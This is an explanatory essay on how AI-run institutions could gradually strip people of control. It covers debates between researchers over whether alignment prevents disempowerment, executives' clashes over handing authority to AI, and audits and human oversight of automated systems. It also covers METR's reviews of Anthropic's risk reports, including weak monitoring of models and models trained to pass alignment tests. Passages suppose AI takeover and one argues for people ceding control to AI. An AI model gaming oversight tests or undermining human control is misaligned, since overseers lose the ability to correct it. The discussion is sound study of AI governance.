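An AI system could be aligned to its operator, to each person who uses it, or to the public as a whole. In the imaginary country, a system can be aligned to one of these without being aligned to the others.

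Suppose the feed, the tutor and the benefits system were perfectly aligned to their operators, so that each pursued what its operator really wants instead of a crude proxy. Wherever the operator and the public want the same thing, most of the damage done by bad proxies would disappear. The school authority wants children to learn, so its tutor would teach them to hold a discussion even though no test covers it. If the minister wants correct decisions, the benefits system would not close claims by wearing claimants out.

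But the platform's owners want profit, and angry stories may earn more than careful ones. The minister may care more about balancing the budget before the election than about giving disabled claimants enough time. The feed would then promote angry stories, and the benefits system would rush claimants. A report about rushed claimants would earn the platform little, so few voters would see it. The institutions would keep moving away from what citizens want, even though each system did what its operators wanted.

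Systems aligned to their users would treat the reader and the claimant better, but users' interests can conflict. Suppose 1,000 pupils compete for 100 university places, which go to those with the highest test scores. Each pupil has an AI tutor aligned to that pupil, and it rightly advises an extra hour of test practice a day, because this improves the pupil's chances. If all 1,000 follow the advice, the university still admits only 100, and every pupil has given up an hour a day that they might have spent on something else.

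A system aligned to the public would have to weigh some pupils' interests against others', and taxpayers' interests against claimants'. People disagree about these trade-offs, which is partly why countries hold elections. If engineers could build systems that gave the public what it wants, including as much say as it wants, the gradual loss of control would end by definition, so saying that alignment solves the problem would be true but not very informative. The main disagreement is over whether the problem would remain if systems were aligned to their operators or individual users.

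### The case that alignment is enough

Kulveit and his coauthors argue that institutions may stop serving people they no longer need. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted on the forum LessWrong that this would leave humans powerless if developers could cheaply align each AI system to the person it works for. He expects people to ask their AI systems what would happen under different ways of running a government or a company, and to reject any that the systems predict would lead to humans losing control. People could still let AI make nearly all daily decisions.

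Shareholders, directors and politicians want to keep their own power, and Greenblatt thinks this is enough for some humans to stay in charge. He does not assume that people are kind or cooperative. For everyone to lose power despite good advice, people would have to be unable to act on a warning they believed. This could happen if everyone would gain from slowing down together but anyone who slowed down alone would lose. Greenblatt accepts that such a trap is possible in principle, but he has not seen a plausible account of one in which humans lose nearly everything.

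*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by the AI researcher Tom Davidson, goes through the economy, culture and the state in turn. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, which their AI systems could invest well. If AI systems earned wages, competition might push their wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that. AI might produce most culture, but people with money would still choose what to consume. Those who chose badly would visibly do worse, and others would copy the people who were flourishing.

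Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies could lose power while truthful AI assistants were warning them. He guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks much of the work can wait, because a gradual problem leaves time to study it and respond.

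Davidson then tries to make the strongest case against his own view. People might prefer AI that flatters them and their political side. Companies might stop selling AI that is truthful on some subjects because it makes them look bad, until even their own staff had no access to it and nobody heard the warning. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still doubts it because companies need AI to be truthful wherever customers can check, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects.

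Davidson's estimate is much less reassuring for ordinary citizens than it first appears, because it concerns a future in which *everyone* loses power, including presidents and chief executives. He finds it much more convincing that most people could lose influence while a few owners and officials keep theirs. He adds that this could happen through markets and competition, without those few setting out to seize power. In the imaginary country, that would leave voters with no say over their schools.

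Robodebt shows the limits of good advice, since it went ahead after government lawyers had warned that it was unlawful. This doesn't refute Greenblatt, because the lawyers warned of harm to claimants, not of a threat to ministers' own power. But it suggests that truthful advisers mainly protect the people who receive their advice and can act on it.

### The reply from Kulveit, Krueger and others

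In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit distinguishes two meanings of "aligned". If it means that an AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts tolerably well, he thinks people could still lose power. If it means that an AI does what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, he agrees that the danger depends on misalignment.

Kulveit expects the AI systems inside an institution to serve the institution rather than the person who nominally leads it. He compares such leaders to British kings. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from the customs collectors of the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money himself. Today the king has almost no say in what the authority collects or how the money is spent.

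Another participant in the discussion objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I defied parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to them. This is a good objection, since the history looks more like a series of takeovers than drift. Still, the monarchy shows that an office can keep its formal rights for centuries after losing effective control.

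Kulveit also sees a dilemma for governments. If a government's AI systems serve the state in general, officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, a republic becomes something close to a dictatorship. Davidson asks why the officials would not see this coming and change the systems' goals, and why systems that really served the state would not pursue its formal aims, such as protecting its people.

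Part of Kulveit's answer is that some warnings are useless. He imagines someone asking a wise and law-abiding AI whether people are losing power. The AI confirms that they are and recommends a massive reform of government, but it cannot help with this because that would be illegal and the government's own systems are monitoring the conversation. It offers mental health advice instead. The joke is exaggerated, because democracies allow people to campaign for massive reform. But advising a claimant who has lost her benefit to change the constitution does little to help her get it back.

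The quality of people's questions also matters. AI researcher Steven Byrnes's half-serious "law of conservation of wisdom" holds that an AI that satisfies foolish people's preferences does not make them any wiser. A minister may ask how to get through the next election and receive an excellent answer. Developers could build an AI that pushes her to consider claimants as well. But as Byrnes points out, such a system is designed to change people, so it is no longer simply under their control.

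The AI researcher David Krueger, one of Kulveit's coauthors, puts more emphasis on competition. He imagines two rival teams of people and AI. The people in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible within a week. The people in team B ask for the same, but on the condition that they stay in charge. Only the stronger team survives. Krueger predicts that team A will survive, and that its people will no longer be in charge.

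Greenblatt replied that team B's AI could compete just as hard and leave only the final use of the winnings to its people, which would put it at almost no disadvantage. If the teams had not yet solved alignment, team B would have to stop and work on it. If one team starts with a random lead of up to three months and team B pauses for one month, team B would still be ahead a third of the time. If the month's work had an even chance of success, team B would win with its people in charge in one case out of six, compared with one in two if alignment had needed no extra work. The pause would greatly reduce team B's chances, but it would happen only once.

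Krueger expects safer systems to keep performing much worse, so competition will stop people from adopting a solution to alignment even after someone has found it. In the discussion of Davidson's essay, he adds that leaders might knowingly agree to let an AI take over after a hundred years in return for wealth and power until then. Once some leaders agreed, others would have to do the same or fall behind.

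### What would change their minds

Both sides think most people could lose influence, but they disagree about whether the people at the top would lose it too. The answer depends on three questions that evidence could help settle.

| Question | Evidence for Greenblatt and Davidson | Evidence for Kulveit and Krueger |
|---|---|---|
| Do leaders steer their institutions? | Leaders who dislike what their AI systems are doing change the systems and keep their posts | Leaders who try this lose their posts or achieve nothing |
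| Does human control cost something once or repeatedly? | Organisations that keep people in charge catch up with those that don't | They fall further behind with each new generation of AI |
| Do better advisers help rivals cooperate? | Rivals with capable AI negotiators keep agreements that others could not | The negotiators find new ways to threaten, and agreements still fail |

A small calculation shows how much depends on the second question. Two platforms start with the same number of readers, and only one keeps human editors. If keeping them loses the platform a tenth of its readers once, it ends up with 47% of the two platforms' combined readers. If it loses a tenth of its remaining readers every year while its rival's readership stays the same, its share falls to 26% after ten years and 11% after twenty.

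The third question comes from David Duvenaud, another of Kulveit's coauthors, who says he is unsure of the answer. AI diplomats might end an arms race between small states, or they might be drawn into a contest to commit to a threat first. The *Worse Together* experiments offer a little evidence for each possibility, because separate agents in the clinic test did worse than a single one until the researchers gave them simple instructions. However, rival states have no authority above them that could instruct every agent, as the researchers could.

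### Would it be wrong to hand over control?

Both sides in that debate mostly treat loss of control as something to avoid. Davidson also questions this. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be better in all these respects. He compares leaving important decisions to humans with leaving them to a ten-year-old. If people had strong evidence that an AI was deeply aligned, he says, not handing over control could be "a grave mistake".

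The philosopher John Danaher reached a different conclusion in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means government by algorithm. He builds on the philosopher David Estlund's argument that even if some people know better than others what a government should do, this does not give them the right to rule, because others can reasonably refuse to accept their expertise as a reason to obey. Danaher applies this to algorithms whose reasoning people cannot follow. Such algorithms may produce better results, but they leave people less able to take part in public decisions or understand them, and he thinks legitimacy requires some participation and some understanding. He considers several remedies, including human review, and doubts that they would be enough.

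The welfare ministry is a good test of both arguments. Suppose officials decide 100,000 claims a year and get 8% of them wrong, while an AI system would get 3% wrong. With no appeals in either case, 5,000 fewer people a year would receive a wrong decision under the AI system. Anyone who would reject the system on principle should have to explain that choice to the people it would have spared.

But appeals change the comparison. The table shows how many claims end with the wrong result if two in five appeals are justified and the people who review them get 8% wrong, the same error rate as the officials.

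| Who decides | No appeals | Half of those wronged appeal | All of those wronged appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 8,000 | 4,800 | 1,600 |
| AI system | 3,000 | 1,800 | 600 |

A system that nobody can question makes fewer mistakes than officials do if only half of the people wronged by officials appeal, but more if all of them appeal. Robodebt's victims often assumed the error was their own, so half may be the more realistic figure. The table also shows that human reviewers can improve the system's results even though they are less accurate than it is, because two-fifths of the decisions that reach them are wrong and they get only 8% wrong.

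Judging by these invented numbers, Davidson's argument seems to support an accurate system much better with appeals than without them. Appeals also help the ministry check whether the 3% figure is still true. If the system began to misjudge people with irregular pay during a recession, claimants would be among the first to know.

Danaher's argument would still apply even if the system made no mistakes. Suppose the law gives a benefit to anyone who cannot do "suitable" work, and the system decides that a night shift is suitable for a single mother. There may be no correct answer. If the system cannot explain its decision, she cannot argue that the rule is unfair, and parliament cannot see how the system interprets its law. The argument is weaker for a tax assessment that only applies a published formula.

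The argument that the problem would remain is also weaker if voters knowingly delegate the decision and can take it back. Many democracies let an independent central bank set interest rates, though few voters could follow its models. But the bank has a mandate, publishes its reasons, and keeps its powers only while the law allows it to. An AI benefits system on the same terms could be legitimate even if few claimants understood how it worked. But parliament must still be able to run the ministry without the system, or it can't in practice take the decision back.

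### The dispute among AI companies

The people who build these systems argued publicly about the same question in November 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already raised it at a Federal Reserve event in July 2025, when he listed three ways AI might threaten society. According to The Washington Times (2025), the third was that people would come to rely on systems they cannot understand, and that "even without a drop of malevolence from anyone, society can just veer off".

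Some people in the industry expect humans to hand control to AI. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI but was speaking for himself, named this expectation in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share the view because they think the handover is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who fits this account. He told Teslo that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived and feared extinction more.

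In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that, according to her sources, some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured letting AI decide where lives or safety are at stake, but noted that he had also described many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide less well. A company spokesperson told her that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

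Other executives had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' to AI*, 2026). Earlier that month, Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026).

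Amodei replied within hours that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he too called handing over governance "a terrible idea". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that more AI autonomy in particular tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases" and will save many lives. But he also said that some uses may have to slow down or stop, to limit job losses or to prevent AI from building its successors with too little supervision.

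Amodei cited his earlier essays and interviews in favour of democratic oversight, but BNN Bloomberg notes that he did not address the remarks about turning decisions over to AI. Axios stood by its report. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with him about the slogans. Castro suggests that the executives may differ less in what they do than in what they say.

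Amodei's distinction between tasks and governance is clear for driving a car or passing a law, but a benefits decision falls in between. The ministry sees deciding one claim as a task, while the claimant sees the government exercising power over her. When one system decides every claim, its decisions settle what the law means in practice, even though parliament never voted to let an AI govern. A ministry could hand over all its tasks one at a time, for good reasons, without any single step at which someone handed over governance.

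Five days later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that each company show it has adequate safeguards before passing the next threshold. The companies would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Such limits might help prevent a takeover, but they would do much less about drift, because the feed, the tutor and the benefits system don't have to be smarter than people to cause it.

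In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) rejects the premise that the companies share, arguing that their whole project is to build machines that replace people and that nobody voted for this. His objection applies to Altman and Wang as much as to Amodei. An executive can sincerely want democratic control over finished AI systems and still have decided, without asking voters, that society will have to deal with them.

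Companies can also try to build human control into their models, as Anthropic says it does with Claude. Suppose every company went further and required its models always to accept shutdown and to give up any task they could finish only by disobeying an instruction.

Rules like these would remove some dangers, including a benefits system that resists correction. But they mainly protect the people who give the model its instructions. If the ministry used a model that followed every rule, a claimant still could not shut it down or make it reconsider her case. The minister could shut it down, but if the ministry had no caseworkers left, nobody would decide the claims.

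## Do audits and human sign-off keep people in control?

A claimant who can't shut down the ministry's system or make it reassess her case has to rely on other people to check it. Laws on automated decisions mostly offer her either an auditor, who examines the system as a whole, or an official, who signs off on her individual case.

### How an audit works

An *audit* compares a system with a stated standard. Its scope, set at the start, determines what the auditor examines. If the welfare ministry asks only whether its system treats men and women alike, the auditor will probably not report that the system exhausts claimants.

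The auditor then needs access, which at a minimum means the ministry's documents. With more access, the auditor can submit made-up claims to the system and see how changing one detail changes the decision. With full access, the auditor can also inspect the model, its training data and its past decisions, and question the staff.

The auditor might next test the system by having an experienced caseworker decide 1,000 randomly chosen claims again without seeing the system's answers. If 30 of the system's decisions are wrong, its true error rate is probably between 2% and 4%. But perhaps only 20 of the 1,000 claims come from people with irregular pay. If the system gets five of those 20 wrong, the overall error rate will still look low. The auditor would need a separate, larger sample of this group, and would have to suspect a problem before asking for one.

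Finally, the auditor writes a report. The one that X (2025) published under European law is 86 pages long and contains the auditor's opinion, a statement by X's management, and an appendix with the timing and result of each test. Auditors can rarely force an operator to act on a report. That power usually lies with a regulator, a court or a minister.

Who hires the auditor also matters. In an *internal* audit, the operator's own staff check the system. In a *commissioned* audit, the operator chooses and pays an outside firm. In an *independent* audit, someone else appoints the auditor and the law guarantees access, so the operator can't refuse or steer the audit. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which decides for itself what to examine in government, independently audited nine government algorithms and found that only three met all its basic requirements.

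### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act uses the word "independent" more loosely. It applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess the risks their services create, including to elections and public debate, and take steps to reduce them. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit, as Google (2025) notes in its response to an audit. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the platform has a month to adopt the recommended changes or explain why it won't. The European Commission can then investigate and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

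These audits do find faults. In the first round, in 2024, auditors examined 19 services, and every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). A year later, positive opinions had risen from 72% to 79% and negative ones had fallen from 11% to 6%, according to KPMG (2026), itself an audit firm.

Platforms may have improved, but they also influence their audit results. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some compliance benchmarks came from the platforms themselves. A platform can therefore receive a positive opinion by meeting a standard it wrote. Auditors also differed greatly in how deeply they examined AI systems. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than most, including on matters the Commission was already investigating. DSA Observatory's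 *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X then hired another firm, BDO, instead of working through FTI's recommendations. This could discourage other auditors from being critical if they want to be hired again.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million on X. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists among the reasons a blue checkmark that misled users and an advertising archive that outsiders could not properly search. On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million, largely because the company's 2024 risk assessment was deficient, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. It later fined AliExpress, another marketplace, €550 million over its assessment and handling of similar risks.

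Platforms can no longer treat a risk assessment as a formality. But damage to public debate is much harder to prove than the danger of a toy that an inspector can buy on Temu. The Commission opened proceedings over X's recommender in December 2023. More than two years later it extended them and began to investigate how X had assessed the risks of its Grok AI tool, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. The feed in the imaginary country could do a lot of harm in that time.

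### Rules for schools and public offices

For AI in schools and welfare offices, the EU relies more on human oversight. Its AI Act classes many such systems as high-risk. Makers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, avoid over-relying on them, and override or stop them. Operators must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and benefits.

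Since 2019, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to assess automated decisions. A department answers a questionnaire about a planned system, and the resulting score places the system in one of four levels. The system may act alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two upper ones.

The department fills in the questionnaire itself, and good safeguards reduce the score by 15%. For a system that scores 55%, this reduction lowers it from the third level to the second, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Rewarding departments for taking precautions is sensible, but it also allows promised safeguards to replace that person, so someone needs to check that the safeguards work.

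Auditors and claimants cannot question a system they don't know exists, so some governments publish *algorithm registers*, lists of the automated systems they use. Canada launched a federal register in November 2025 with more than 400 entries. Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but it held only 33 records by January 2025, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee.

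New York City publishes an annual list of the AI tools its agencies report using. In 2023 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework" (City & State, 2023). When his office returned to the subject in 2026, the city still relied on agencies to report their own tools. A city spokesperson replied that the list published in March contained a record number of tools (City & State, 2026). A longer list could mean that agencies use more AI or that they report it more honestly, and finding out which would require checking the agencies that reported nothing.

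### New York's test of compulsory audits

New York City has also tried compulsory audits, for software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use such software to have an outside auditor test it for bias each year, to publish a summary and to notify applicants.

The main test compares how often the software puts forward people from different groups. Suppose it puts forward 200 of 1,000 men (20%) and 80 of 500 women (16%). The *impact ratio* for women is 16 divided by 20, or 0.8. The auditor makes the same comparison for racial and ethnic groups. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose software put forward women at half the rate of men could publish that figure and comply, though it might face a discrimination lawsuit under other laws. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the software picks people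 who are good at the job.

Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had collected what they believed were all the public reports, 44 in total, covering 116 audits.

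The small number does not prove that hundreds of employers broke the law, because the city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer that says its recruiters make up their own minds can decide that the law does not apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that is exempt. In New York, a recruiter's sign-off can therefore remove the employer's duty to have an audit, even if the recruiter accepts every recommendation.

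Enforcement was also weak. The comptroller's office examined how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law up to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department. The department relied on complaints to find violators, so when complaints didn't get through, it could wrongly conclude that companies were obeying the law.

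The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the software. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so stricter enforcement might persuade many more employers to publish. Only a second auditor, from a different level of government, showed that the first check was not working.

### Can an official catch the system's mistakes?

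People who work with an automated adviser often stop checking things for themselves, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flight task with reliable instruments. Some also had a computer that was supposed to alert them to important events. When the computer missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the computer recommended an action that the instruments showed was wrong, students followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

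Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced got only 20% right and the most experienced got 46%. Since experience helped considerably, a ministry that stops training caseworkers is also weakening its future reviewers.

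Pressures at work can also discourage staff from overruling software. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Jędrzej Niklas (2019) reported for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch that clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. They lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors and thought the software was objective. A low rate of changes could also mean that the software was usually right, so a ministry can't judge its reviewers by that figure alone.

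Some officials resist bad advice. In three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no evidence that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually wary.

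The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a computer-generated risk score before deciding whether to investigate. The fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them, and were used to making such judgments. A reviewer who sees only the system's own summary of a benefit claim has no other information to check it against.

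Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that required participants to make their own decision first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the suggestion did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. A ministry that let staff preference decide would therefore probably choose a design that did less to reduce over-reliance.

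Reviewers can also reverse correct decisions. Suppose a system decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 3,000 wrong. Officials review every claim and correct half of the mistakes, which leaves 1,500. If they also reverse 2% of the 97,000 correct decisions, they add 1,940 mistakes, and the total rises from 3,000 to 3,440. The review reduces mistakes only if officials reverse fewer than about 1.5% of correct decisions. They would do more good by concentrating on appeals and other cases where mistakes are more likely.

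A ministry could measure both rates by slipping claims with known answers into the reviewers' work. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to luggage X-rays. If reviewers caught only 60 of 200 planted errors, the ministry would know that its safeguard misses most errors of that kind.

Few rules require such evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. Worse, he argues, the policies make flawed systems seem legitimate, because an agency can promise that an official will check a system's decisions and so justify a purchase it otherwise could not. When something goes wrong, the official gets the blame,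 although the managers who bought the system had more control over it.

Green wants agencies to show, before they use a system, that it suits its task and that the planned oversight works, and to submit this evidence to public review. The Allegheny case is a good reason to keep people involved. It is also consistent with Green's position, because he objects to assuming that oversight works, and in Allegheny someone had checked whether it did.

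### What an outside reviewer learned about Anthropic

An auditor's conclusion can depend on evidence that the public never sees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed a company's own argument that its models were safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presented its case on misalignment as numbered claims, including that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also included a review in which Claude, the company's own model, evaluated the assessment.

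In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the risk may not stay low as the models improve.

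Examples that Anthropic included in the internal version of the report but left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, and could not have discovered this alone.

Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. It did neither, and they changed no conclusions in response to its comments. But if Anthropic had vetoed the review, readers would not have known it existed unless someone leaked it.

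Anthropic widened this access in October 2026. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company announced on the 15th that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools almost as its own risk team does, and that it would have no veto over publishing their risk analysis. Anthropic can still withhold confidential details. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence missing, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

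Reviewers can disagree with a company under these terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then published an updated review and expected the company to revise the public report accordingly. METR can get a company to improve its argument, but it has no legal power to make the company change a model.

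Anthropic's chief executive compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR itself discloses. These are serious objections to relying on METR as a regulator, but weaker objections to having it inside Anthropic at all, since the public learned things from METR's published disagreements that Anthropic had not disclosed.

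There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control, a problem Cotra (2026) raises in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Even a government inspector with full legal powers would face it. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests in particular. Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" companies' claims about this risk, and wants companies to publish their evidence so that outsiders can work out what good evidence looks like.

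### How three systems can pass and still cause drift

Error rates in a benefits office are much easier to measure than an AI's hidden aims. But the three systems in the imaginary country could all pass competent audits while pushing one another off course.

Suppose the stories are true in the loop where the feed's coverage of benefit fraud leads readers to report more of their neighbours. The platform's auditor finds hardly any false stories. The schools' auditor finds that the lessons are factually correct and test scores have risen. The ministry's auditor finds that the claims its system picks for investigation contain more fraud than randomly chosen claims, as they should. All three auditors are right, yet honest claimants face more investigations each year, and voters come to believe that fraud is far more common than it is.

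Chin and colleagues point out that control also requires the systems to fit together. Most audits check a single system against its own standard, so they can miss a bad fit between systems.

The closest official attempt at a wider view covers only platforms. In November 2025 the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, published its first yearly report on risks that recur across the largest services, including risks to public debate and elections, according to eucrim. A second report has followed, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*. Such a report can show that several feeds share a problem, but not whether the problem extends to schools or welfare offices.

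### What a cross-institution audit would measure

An audit of the whole arrangement could begin with the registers. The auditor would list which systems share a model or supplier, and which use data that another system has produced or influenced.

The auditor could then put the same 10,000 factual questions about public life to the feed's chatbot, the tutor and the benefits system. If each got 5% wrong and their errors were independent, all three would get the same question wrong about once. If all three were wrong on 200 questions, citizens could not rely on one system to expose another's mistakes. Some questions are hard, so this result would not prove that the systems had influenced each other. But schools and newspapers could use it to see which subjects need a human expert or a different source.

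To measure influence, the auditor needs to see how one institution responds when another changes. For example, the platform might show fewer fraud stories in 30 of 60 districts for three months. If people there then reported fewer neighbours and the ministry opened fewer investigations, the auditor could estimate how strongly the institutions are coupled, which the toy model assumed. The ministry would also investigate several hundred randomly chosen claims each year to show whether fraud was rising or officials were only looking harder.

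A strong objection to the district experiment is that a state able to order a platform to hide stories in 30 districts could use the same power before an election. It would be safer to study changes that happen anyway. Platforms often release updates in some places before others, and an auditor who knew the dates could compare the districts without choosing what anyone reads. The estimates would be less precise, because the platform might have chosen those places for a reason, but the added safety seems worth the loss of precision.

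The auditor would also have to ask citizens what they want from the press, schools and the welfare office, and compare this with what they get. The survey should question the same people every year, including some who rarely use the feed or chatbots. If heavy users grew more satisfied while their knowledge of the benefit rules got worse, satisfaction would be a poor guide to how well the institutions serve them. The survey should start before the systems are widely used, because later there may be no light users left to compare with heavy users.

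In most countries, no single body has the power to inspect AI systems across both public institutions and private media. A national audit office can usually examine a ministry and often state schools, but not a private company's social media feed. The European Commission can demand data from a large platform but has no general power to inspect a country's welfare office. The Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request platform data to study risks to society. Zornetta (2026) treats the Act's audits as one of several such transparency tools. A national audit office could combine these tools by working with those researchers.

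Parliament could order the audit by law, specifying the question, the data each operator must provide and a publication date. It should not let the platform, the school authority or the ministry choose the auditor, given how X responded to a critical auditor. The auditor should not have the power to rewrite the feed or the curriculum, because an office that could correct all three institutions would itself be dangerous. It would publish its findings, describe anything it had to withhold, and leave others to decide what to change.

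## Which institutional checks could keep AI-run institutions answerable to voters?

An auditor can report that an AI-run media feed, school tutor and benefits system are pushing one another away from their intended goals, but someone else must have the power to change them. Voters have that power in principle, but they vote only once every few years and must judge all of a government's policies together, so they cannot vote for its roads and against the way its benefits system treats irregular pay.

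Kulveit and colleagues sort the remedies into four kinds. Governments can measure how much influence people are losing, for example by tracking how many major company decisions AI systems make. They can limit what AI systems may do or own, and tax the revenue AI generates to pay for human work. They can strengthen people's own influence through faster democratic procedures, laws that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue on a citizen's behalf. The most ambitious remedy is to align a whole society of people and machines, which Kulveit and colleagues think will need basic research. They admit that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. Later proposals are more detailed, but hardly anyone has tested them.

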